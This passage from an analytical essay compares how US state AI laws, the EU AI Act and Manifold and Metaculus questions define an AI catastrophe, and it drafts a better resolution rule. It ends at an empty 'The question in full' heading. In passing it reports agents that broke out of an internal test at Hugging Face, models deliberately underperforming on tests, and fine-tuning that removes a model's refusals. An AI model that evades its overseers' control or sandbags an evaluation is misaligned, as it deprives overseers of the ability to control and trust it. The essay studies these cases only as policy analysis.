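| Scenario | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first signed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case, 4 × 10^25 operations | No | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Same model, lightly modified by an outside group | No | Probably not | No | No | No |
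| 1.2 × 10^26 operations, maker earns $300 million | Yes, if the computing cost over $100 million | Yes, if the computing cost over $100 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations, maker has no US presence | Yes, if the computing cost over $100 million | Probably, on the same condition | Yes, on paper | Probably | Yes, on paper |

The casualty thresholds count people anywhere, so it hardly matters that all the victims are abroad. The one complication is that SB 1047's cyberattack category covers only infrastructure that matters to California, so the deaths would have to qualify as the result of an unsupervised crime by the model instead.

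### Computing power and revenue

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends on the law's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, not its revenue threshold of $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the risk has to come from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, so the risk from it can't meet the definition, however many people it helps to kill.

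The revenue threshold only separates large frontier developers from the rest, and the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention large frontier developers. A catastrophe caused by the $300 million company's model would therefore count under the statute just as one caused by Google's would. The company has fewer duties, though, and doesn't have to publish a safety plan.

Even careful readers can mix up the two. KQED said the duty to report incidents applies to "the largest developers", but it applies to every frontier developer. A resolver who made the same mistake might settle the second variation as no because the company was too small. The mistake is understandable, since all three current laws reserve their main penalties for large frontier developers. The smaller company must report the attack but faces no civil penalty under these provisions if it doesn't.

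Revenue is also a poor guide to the size of an AI laboratory. The $500 million threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, so a laboratory with ten employees and no customers would be "large" if a large retailer owned it, while one with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would not. Neither the owner's revenue nor the lack of sales affects whether the hospital deaths count.

The two earlier texts have no revenue test, but they require the model's computing to have cost more than $100 million. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the larger model in the last two variations would cost $120 million and qualify, but a modest fall in prices would disqualify it. Both use market prices for cloud computing, and the first RAISE Act specifies American prices, so a resolver can ignore what the foreign company paid. But both texts leave the assessment to the developer, which may never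 publish it.

According to AGORA, SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new computing threshold from 2027, with 10^26 applying until it did. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no agency will set one, so a question that copied the text would always use 10^26. It would also include the bill's annual inflation adjustment to dollar amounts, which a resolver could easily miss.

The "probably not" entries for the first RAISE Act come from its rule on smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model. The hospital model could count if the foreign company had trained it on the output of an American frontier model, since the computing would have cost about $40 million at the price above, well over the minimum for such models. But the company would also need to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, which this model alone would not reach. A resolver would need to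 know how the company had obtained its training data, and the company might have good reason to hide that. The amended act avoids the problem by excluding these imitations, as MultiState notes.

### When someone else modifies the model

Criminals rarely need to train a model much further. They might fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests, but that could take a tiny fraction of the original computing. Total computing would stay close to 4 × 10^25, so the answer would still be no.

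The later laws have a gap when the modification is much larger. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original maker used 4 × 10^25 operations and a second company used another 7 × 10^25 to improve the published model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the improved version would seem to be a frontier model. But SB 53 and New York's amended act define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Read strictly, neither the original maker nor the second company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much on its own. The attack would therefore involve a frontier model but could not meet the definition.

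The second company could be a frontier developer if the original run counts as computing it "used", and the rule for adding up operations somewhat supports that reading. The reading is easier under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", because those specifications include the original run. The same attack could therefore plausibly qualify in Illinois but not in California, although most summaries treat the definitions as identical.

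A modified copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations should still be a frontier model, because fine-tuning doesn't undo the original training. Hochul's memorandum on the first RAISE Act, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, mentioned incident reports about modified frontier models, but the reporting section of the amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, has no separate rule for modified models.

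### Published weights

None of the three current laws excludes a model because its weights are public. They define "deploy" to include making a model available to outsiders for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open release well. Even if publishing the weights didn't count as deployment, the definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing a model, which the maker of an open-weight model has done.

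Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's act. If the gang had downloaded the model from an American platform that only hosted it, the catastrophe would still fall outside the act's definition if the model's foreign developer did not qualify as a frontier developer.

Open release matters more for critical safety incidents, because most of the four kinds fit an open-weight model badly. Nobody needs permission to download published weights, so it is hard to gain unauthorised access to them. Once a gang is running the model on its own servers, the developer has no controls or monitoring for the model to subvert, so the model can't easily deceive the developer. Loss of control might apply, but the laws don't specify whether the developer, the gang or somebody else has to lose it. In practice,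 an attack with an open-weight model would mostly have to qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk, and so meet the casualty threshold and the other conditions of that definition. A question about critical safety incidents would therefore tend to miss harms from open-weight models that fall below that threshold, even very large ones.

### Who is within reach of a state law

New York's act covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. This territorial limit, which is the same in both versions of the act, probably excludes very few open-weight models, even those from foreign companies with no American presence. If New Yorkers can download the weights, the company has arguably made the model available there. Even one student running it on a computer in Buffalo might mean that it is "operating" in the state. The limit would matter more for a closed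 model that a foreign company offered only to customers in its own country.

SB 53 has no such clause. The engrossed Illinois bill mentions the state in the duty of large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, but it has no general limit on the act's scope. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says all three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. That is a reasonable reading of New York's text. The California and Illinois texts do not make accessibility the test, and the conclusion there depends on the absence of a limit.

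A court might also impose a limit that the legislature left out. The Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine, restricts a state's power to burden trade beyond its borders. MultiState suggests that New York's clause could help protect its law from such a challenge, while California's law has no equivalent. California's wording is the most convenient for forecasting, but it may be the least secure in court. This need not affect a question that copies only the definition, but it could matter a great deal if the question asks whether an event is "covered by" SB 53.

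New York's amended act and the Illinois bill, like the first RAISE Act, leave government bodies out of their definitions of a "person." If a foreign ministry had trained the hospital model, it would not be a frontier developer in either state, and the deaths would not count. SB 53 uses the word "person" but doesn't define it in its list of terms.

Even where the definition covers the foreign company, a public body might never confirm it. The developer must report the attack, but one with no American business has little reason to comply. The public can also submit reports, but the California office has to review only those from developers. The attorney general could seek penalties if the company were a large frontier developer, though collecting them would be hard if it had no American assets. In the hospital case, a prosecutor would probably pursue the gang before pursuing the model's maker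 for paperwork violations.

Illinois and New York will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A company's presence on a list would be useful evidence that it had trained a frontier model, but its absence would prove very little, because the company might have too little revenue to qualify, have trained a smaller model or have ignored the law.

A resolver could apply the definition without waiting for a state to act. But if the criteria required an official finding, the last variation would almost certainly resolve no.

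### The European Union's lower threshold

The European Union's AI Act would treat the original model differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The model in the hospital case took four times that many. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so the act can cover a small but unusually dangerous model. The American definitions have no comparable provisions.

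The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, although Crowell & Moring gives it as the threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission uses an indicative figure of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models that can generate language, images or video. A model trained with a thousandth of the American laws' compute threshold could therefore still be covered by part of the European law.

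The act applies to a model once someone has placed it on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, and excludes models used only for research or development before that. A company with no American office could easily meet this condition, and its revenue wouldn't take the model out of the systemic-risk category. Publishing the weights might free the company from certain duties, because the act exempts some free and open-source models from them, but according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, the exemption applies only if the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

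Europe also has a clearer rule for outsiders who modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computing. For the hospital model, that limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If nobody knows how much computing the original model took, Mondaq describes a fallback limit of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a company exceeding the limit with such a model must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission. A gang that only removed the model's refusals would stay far below the limit, but the original model would keep its classification.

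The EU act would still need changes before a forecasting question could use it for resolution criteria. Its thresholds, like the American ones, determine which companies have duties, and its systemic-risk category does not specify a number of deaths. A question author could use the lower threshold of 10^25 operations and the market test, but the question would still exclude an attack that used a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations.

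### Whether models below the threshold matter

These gaps matter if models below 10^26 operations could also cause a catastrophe. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave this possibility as one of his reasons for rejecting SB 1047. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill targeted, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He framed the choice as whether to use a threshold based on cost and computing power or to evaluate a system's actual risks.

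Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same computing threshold of 10^26. The new law was even narrower in one way, because it covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. SB 1047, which he vetoed, would have covered any AI model of sufficient size and cost, potentially including a huge model built purely for hacking. The narrower scope is easier to defend given that SB 53 imposes lighter duties. A computing threshold also lets a company work out before training whether the law will cover its model, whereas it can't know how dangerous the finished model will be. A forecasting question doesn't have to give companies that advance notice.

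The California legislature accepted much of Newsom's point. Its finding about future dangers covers models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier", and the hospital model is behind the frontier even though its maker is rich. SB 53 also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving general-purpose models below the threshold. Taken literally, such incidents are impossible, because each of the four kinds of critical safety incident depends on a frontier model or a catastrophic risk. The drafters presumably meant similar events, but the strict definition would not count them.

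Published figures suggest that leading open-weight models have been below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is to estimate training operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own total and is close to the hospital model's. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

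Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be much larger. The rule of thumb also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and error that can take a lot of computing. If a developer publishes neither its token count nor its total computing, outsiders can only guess from its hardware or the model's performance. If their estimate were 9 × 10^25 with an uncertainty of even 20%, a resolver couldn't tell whether the model was over the threshold.

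Criminals and spies have already used foreign and open-weight models, though the attacks caused nothing close to 300 deaths. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which it tentatively linked to a Russian state hacking group. The malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 32 billion parameters would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over thirty times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The Qwen model was therefore almost certainly trained with far too little computation to meet any of the American definitions. LameHug shows that attackers will use such models, but not that a model of that size could run an attack on hospitals by itself.

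Growth in training compute is the best evidence that the gap may close. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that unnamed analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If many of those models are open-weight, an attacker in 2030 may well choose one that the laws cover. The threshold would then exclude far fewer disasters than it does now.

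But the projection is for the number of models above the threshold, and the share of attacks that involve them depends on which models attackers use. Attackers may prefer smaller models that are cheaper to run. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given hacking skill halved every year (an invented rate), a skill that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030. Hundreds of models could then be above the threshold while dangerous abilities spread to models well below it.

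If the share of covered attacks does rise, forecasts become harder to compare over time. Suppose the annual chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills more than 50 people stays at 4%, while the share of such attacks that use a model above the threshold rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2030. The right forecast for a statute-based question, ignoring its other conditions, would rise fivefold, from 0.4% to 2%, even though the danger hadn't changed.

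## How existing forecasting questions define an AI catastrophe

Published questions about AI disasters mostly avoid the problem of a changing share of covered models because their authors wrote their own definitions. No published question appears to use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, or the definition of critical harm in SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, as its resolution criteria. Question authors may be tempted to copy a statute, and somebody may have done so in a private tournament or an obscure market, but the practice seems uncommon so far.

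Even questions about legislation tend to use their own wording rather than a statute's. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* follows a Metaculus question on whether the federal government will impose a new AI safety requirement in 2026. It defines a requirement as one "intended to prevent material harm" from an AI system's capabilities or misuse, and gives examples such as incident reporting, rather than pointing to the duties in an existing state law. The closest borrowing from a statute is in how questions define a "frontier" model. One set from February 2026, on matters such as whether a laboratory will catch a model deliberately underperforming in a test, counts a model as "frontier" if it took more than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 uses the same figure, but so did a federal executive order in 2023, and the questions also accept any model that a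 leading laboratory markets as its flagship.

### Five questions compared with SB 53

Five questions define harm from scratch. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires an event that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars. By autumn 2025, 141 forecasters gave it an 80% chance. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has nearly the same thresholds. Manifold is a website where people trade on outcomes with play money, and the price serves as the forecast. In July 2025, its traders gave a 34% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

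Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is based on a question by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini about how much harm an AI system will cause within any three days by 2027. In December 2025, traders put a 64% chance on the lowest range, under 100 deaths or $100 million. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* has a deadline at the end of 2035 and stood at 73% in February 2026. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million of damage during 2026. It stood at 25% in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach.

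The Carlini market had three traders and the MIT market had six, so their prices are weak evidence about the risk. Their wording is still worth comparing because it shows which conditions someone thinks of when they don't have a legislature's concerns.

| Definition | Which models | Where | Deliberate misuse by people | Causal test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Frontier models of frontier developers | No express limit | Counts if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon or acts unsupervised | Developer's activity would "materially contribute" | Nobody by default, though a court might in a dispute |
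| Metaculus, 100 deaths or $1 billion | Any AI | Anywhere | Does not count | "Precipitated by AI malfunction" | Metaculus administrators |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | "Sufficiently advanced" AI | Anywhere | Counts if the AI does the planning | Direct consequence of the AI's behaviour, and would not have happened without it | The creator, who can annul unclear cases |
| Manifold, Carlini's question | Any AI | Anywhere | Probably does not count | AI was "the primary cause" | The creator |
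| Manifold, MIT's 1,000 deaths | Deployed systems | Anywhere | Counts | AI was "a primary cause" | Official or major news reports, then the creator or moderators |
| Manifold, loss of control | Any AI | Anywhere | Does not count | Damage "directly attributable" to uncontrolled behaviour | The creator, from filings, databases and news |

None of the five questions has a territorial limit or a threshold for computing power, training cost or revenue. In the hypothetical hospital attack by a foreign open-weight model, a resolver would not need to know how the company trained the model or whether it had an office in New York. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a Metaculus question on AI cyberattacks, does have a territorial limit. It covers only members of the G20 group of large economies, perhaps because damage is easier to estimate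 there. It resolved no in January 2025, after forecasters had given it about a 1% chance.

Two of the five questions limit which systems count, though for different reasons from the statutes. The $1 billion market excludes ordinary software bugs and narrow tools such as speech recognition, which leaves its creator to judge what "sufficiently advanced" means. The MIT market requires a system "actually used in the real world (not just a lab demo)". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test, and the main model was unreleased. If a similar escape killed 1,000 people, one trader could argue that nobody had deployed the model, and another that a model attacking real computers is in the real world, whatever its developer intended.

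### Accidents and attacks

The word "malfunction" excludes most deliberate attacks. According to forecasters who have summarised the Metaculus question's fuller criteria, the AI system must behave unexpectedly, and a disaster doesn't count if humans ordered it or if it resulted from negligence such as failing to monitor the system. If a gang tells an agent to shut down a water supply and the agent does so, it has worked as its users wanted, so the 150 deaths in that hypothetical case would not result from a malfunction.

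All five questions would also miss the invented biological attack that killed 200 people after its planners had put hundreds of questions to a chatbot, although SB 53's first category, expert-level help with a weapon, covers attacks of this kind. The creator of the $1 billion market ruled in February 2025 that a disaster counts if a person merely instructs the AI to cause it, but not if the AI serves as a research assistant without overall control, so that market would resolve no. Under Carlini's question, the blame would probably fall on the attackers, and the loss-of-control market excludes misuse by humans. The MIT market covers misuse, but it requires a higher death toll and an AI "directly involved in the operational chain of events", for example by controlling a vehicle or a weapon.

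The hospital accident, in which a model misread infusion pumps and 200 patients died, has roughly the opposite result. SB 53's definition does not include it. The $1 billion market would probably count it, because the market values each death at $10 million, for a total of $2 billion, and its creator lists the collapse of an AI-designed building as a qualifying event. The Metaculus question probably would too, unless the administrators decided that the pharmacists had been negligent. Carlini's question would not, because under its rules a human who knowingly works with a fallible AI system and signs off on its output is to blame.

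Survey evidence suggests that accidents matter at least as much as attacks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an "AI-driven event" that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. SB 53 omits most infrastructure errors and transport accidents, as well as lawful federal military operations. A question that settles only on malfunctions omits attacks, so a question about the total risk has to include both.

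The questions also treat military deaths differently. The $1 billion market counts a strike by AI-led hardware only if the operators did not intend the strike and it would not have happened under manual control. The MIT market lists weapons among the deployed systems it covers and does not require a mistake. One of its traders linked to an article on AI weapons in Ukraine and thought it likely that such weapons would kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. If so, the question could resolve yes because of weapons that worked as intended.

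Some forecasting questions, like the laws, include conditions on what the operators knew. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a market on a million deaths, requires the AI's actions to be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators", whereas SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk. Very few disasters could meet both tests, though one might if experts had foreseen the danger and the operators reasonably had not. The market also excludes cases where operators knew of a risk and ignored it, so an internal memo discovered after the disaster could change the answer to no, however many people had died. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* requires the AI to have done something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. This resembles the first RAISE Act's list of mental states,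 except that "poor judgement" would also include honest mistakes.

### Primary causes

"Primary cause" is no easier to apply than "materially contribute". Carlini's question requires the AI system to be *the* primary cause, which seems to allow only one. If a crash required errors by both a tired pilot and a faulty autopilot, it isn't clear that either was the primary cause. The MIT market requires the AI system to be *a* primary cause, so several can qualify, and it adds that official findings must not attribute the deaths "solely" to human error. Most serious accidents have more than one cause, so this difference in wording could decide many cases.

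In his criteria, Carlini suggests thinking of the primary cause as "who is legally (or morally) at fault". Software cannot be a defendant, so under a strictly legal reading an AI system would never be at fault. He clearly meant something looser, since he includes deaths for which self-driving cars are to blame. But a resolver applying the looser idea would face the same questions about blame that make the RAISE Act's definition so difficult.

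The MIT market has a more practical rule. It requires an official report or a major news organisation to have stated that AI was a primary cause, so the resolver can usually look for a published finding instead of investigating. The infrastructure question by dschwarz and will_aldred similarly required the disaster to be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. Such rules measure what people say about a disaster, and a company may have reasons to blame its software or to protect it. But a volunteer can apply them in an afternoon, and official findings are probably wrong less often than the guesses of a resolver working alone.

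Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) has one of the looser definitions. It required only that the attack use large language models "in some important way" before 2025. It resolved no, so nobody had to decide whether a particular use was important or trivial. Now that hackers routinely use chatbots, the same question would be much harder to settle.

### Disputes and the creator's judgment

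Traders have already argued over several of these definitions, although no disaster has forced a decision. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. A comment on the Manifold page for the $1 billion market suggested that the crash might meet the criteria if ChatGPT or something similar had written the faulty code. Someone replied that they would hesitate to blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, since many programmers use automatic completion and nobody blames it for their bugs. That is reasonable, but the written criteria do not mention human review. They require a direct consequence of an advanced AI's "decisions, actions or output" that would not have happened without the AI. A bug that ChatGPT wrote and a programmer approved could meet that test, unless the market's creator thought that the approval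 made the AI's part indirect.

Another trader wrote "Already has", and somebody asked for a link to the incident. The creator had promised to resolve unclear cases as N/A, which cancels the bets. A third commenter objected that there might be more than one contested event before 2028, and the creator answered that the cancellation would apply to a particular year.

Annulling unclear cases is fair to traders, but it changes what the price means. If *p* is the chance of a clear yes and *q* is the chance of an annulment, a well-informed price is

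*p* / (1 − *q*).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a clear AI disaster has a 10% chance and a disputed one has a 20% chance. The price should then be 12.5%, even though there is a 30% chance of a disaster in which AI may have played a large part. The disputed cases would include most disasters that combine human and AI decisions, which may well be the most common kind.

The examples on the $1 billion market also conflict with its rules. The rules exclude cumulative damage from several incidents, but one example counts a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, even though those deaths would almost certainly happen separately, over months. The creator could treat one faulty chatbot as one event, but then the same reasoning might apply to 400,000 fraudulent phone calls made by the same software.

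On the MIT market, a trader asked about a large fleet of self-driving cars that is safer than human drivers but still kills 1,000 people over time. The creator said these deaths would count if official or news reports blamed the AI. The criteria require "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents", and it is a stretch to call years of unrelated crashes a chain. The ruling also makes a yes resolution more likely as safer self-driving cars become common. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars did 1% of the driving, were half as deadly as human drivers and were blamed for every death, they would reach 1,000 deaths in about five years while saving roughly as many lives. The creator did not expect many such deaths, noting that no Waymo had yet killed anyone.

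An AI wrote the loss-of-control market's description, and some of its terms are hard to reconcile. Harm from "market disruptions" counts as damage, and the background section mentions a chatbot's mistake that erased $100 billion in shareholder value. A trader could conclude that a fall in share prices would be enough, which the $1 billion market generally rules out. Deaths have no dollar value in this market, so an uncontrolled system that killed 500 people but damaged little property might not qualify. The incident must both happen and become public by 31 December 2026. One trader pointed out that an incident from early in the year might only come to light later, and the creator confirmed that any incident in 2026 counts. But a December incident that a company disclosed in January would be too late.

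Carefully written questions can also require awkward rulings. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey included a question on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. The ruling follows from the criteria, but some forecasters may have had this sort of intervention in mind.

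### Deaths, dollars and disagreement

Most of these definitions include both a number of deaths and a sum of money, and the ratio between the two shows how differently authors have weighed them. The definitions include those used in a survey of 272 experts by researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland, described in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), and in a harder version of the Metaculus question.

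| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Queensland survey (Axios) | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold, Carlini's question | 1,000 per unit | $1 billion per unit | $1 million |
| Metaculus and Manifold, 100 deaths or $1 billion | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
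| Metaculus, harder version | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

When the figure in the last column is low, a question will usually resolve yes more easily through financial damage than through deaths, and when it is high, the reverse is usually true. So although the death threshold for "catastrophic" in the experts' survey is 20,000 times SB 53's, an expensive enough cyberattack that killed nobody could meet both definitions. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, and a reader who knows the word from SB 53 could easily misread that result.

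Wording doesn't explain all the differences between forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050, the median experienced forecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 16% chance by 2031, although medians don't combine exactly. On the stricter Metaculus question, which has nearly the same deadline, 36 forecasters gave a 25% chance. By autumn 2025 the forecast was 40%, with 41 forecasters. The stricter question should have the lower probability, because a disaster that met its thresholds would also meet the institute's, and a malfunction is presumably AI-driven. The two groups must disagree about the risk itself, or the small Metaculus group may have given the question little thought.

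For the most extreme outcomes, the institute's researchers have tried definitions with almost no legal content. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, in which the world has fewer than a million people or annual output below $1 trillion. Nobody could resolve a forecast of a million-year collapse, but the definition let two groups compare their beliefs. Over eight weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median forecast for 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptical group's barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%.

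*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines extinction caused by AI as a fall in the human population below 5,000 with AI as "a proximate cause", a phrase from the law of negligence. Its questions about nearer events mostly use checkable amounts instead. One warning sign is that AI systems in a country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population, or 0.5% of its annual output, for more than a year. Eight forecasters rated how much each question would tell them about the risk of extinction, and the highest-rated one was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding badly. It scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value, while the best of the popular platform questions in the comparison scored 0.28%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that harm questions deserve more careful drafting than most have received.

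## Turning a legal definition into a forecasting question

SB 53 can still be a useful starting point for a harm question. Its casualty and damage figures are workable, and its list of dangerous conduct helps forecasters picture what they are forecasting. Most of its other conditions determine which companies have legal duties, and a harm question is better without them. The redraft here covers 2027 to 2030.

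### Changing the clauses

SB 53's definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk". The redraft replaces this with an incident that happened, so counting the deaths doesn't require deciding what people could have foreseen or how large the risk looked beforehand. Foreseeability belongs in the statute because, according to a finding in AGORA's copy, safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks".

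An event-based question needs a start date and a deadline. Metaculus had to resolve a question about a new Facebook feature as ambiguous because Facebook had already introduced it before the question opened, which the author hadn't known. Companies and journalists sometimes reveal AI incidents months after they begin, so the redraft counts only incidents that begin after the question opens.

The next phrase, "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model", becomes "AI", whoever built or ran it and wherever they were. The redraft therefore has no test of computing power, revenue or territory, but it needs a definition of AI. SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", which might cover an ordinary autopilot. The redraft instead requires software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on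 data, which a resolver can usually check from a public description of the product.

The redraft keeps the thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53's list of terms doesn't define serious injury, so the redraft uses a night in hospital as the test. It also counts lost income, which the statute probably doesn't, because published estimates of a cyberattack's cost often combine repair bills with lost business, and a resolver couldn't separate them. It keeps the single-incident rule but defines an incident.

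The forecasting question uses SB 53's list of conduct as examples rather than requirements. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the criteria were met, a test they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. One of their examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators". SB 53's category for a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" has a similar weakness. A clairvoyant could count the patients who died in the intensive-care accident but might not know whether an agent had evaded anyone's control. Using the category only as an example avoids this problem, because the deaths can count without fitting it.

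One comparison replaces the public-information exclusion, the clause about other software and the words "materially contribute". Let *C* be the number of people killed or seriously injured, and *C*₀ the number who would have been if the same people had had no AI. The redraft requires

*C* − *C*₀ > 50,

or the same comparison for losses, with $1 billion in place of 50. It would be simpler to ask whether the attack would have failed without AI, but that would miss some very large harms. If an attack killed 5,000 people and would have killed 60 without AI, the attack would have succeeded either way, yet AI accounted for 4,940 deaths.

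The comparison removes every AI system, not just the one the attackers used. Otherwise, a dangerous model would stop counting once a rival model could give the same help, which is the perverse effect of SB 1047's exclusion. Books, websites and ordinary software stay in the comparison. The harm therefore doesn't count if the model only repeated a library book that the attackers could have found and used, because *C*₀ is then close to *C*. It can count if the model turned scattered papers into a plan the attackers couldn't have made themselves, even if every fact was already published.

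SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity depends on which government acted and on legal opinions that the government may keep secret. Deleting the exclusion would let a question about AI disasters resolve yes because a guided drone hit the soldiers its operator was aiming at. The redraft instead excludes attacks by any country's armed forces with conventional weapons if a person chose or approved the target.

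### Secret evidence and the choice of panel

In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch happened, but the contract settled as "no" because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to comment on an intelligence matter. Gil calls such questions misaligned, meaning their criteria are clear but miss what the person asking cares about. A question that required a state agency to confirm an AI catastrophe could fail in the same way.

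The redraft therefore accepts several kinds of evidence, much as Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* does, but the evidence doesn't have to include a conclusion about AI, because the panel draws that conclusion itself. If the evidence is secret or contested, the panel estimates a probability from what is public, and the question resolves yes if that probability is above 50%.

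A panel could also annul doubtful cases, or settle the question at the probability that the event happened. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends settling ambiguous outcomes at a probability, so that an event that seems 75% likely to have happened settles at 75%. With the invented figures used for the $1 billion market (a 10% chance of a clear disaster and 20% of a disputed one), annulment gave a price of 12.5%. Settling the disputed cases at 50% on average would give 20%, which better reflects the danger. The redraft uses a cut-off because Metaculus doesn't offer settlement at a probability, but platforms that do should use it instead.

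The panel also has to fit the platform's rules. Under Metaculus' guidelines, question writers should not give themselves or other members the power to resolve a question, except through a Resolution Council, whose members the site can replace if they become unavailable. Metaculus also normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The panel in the redraft meets only if somebody has reported a large enough incident with evidence of AI involvement, so in most years resolving the question takes little work.

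### The question in full

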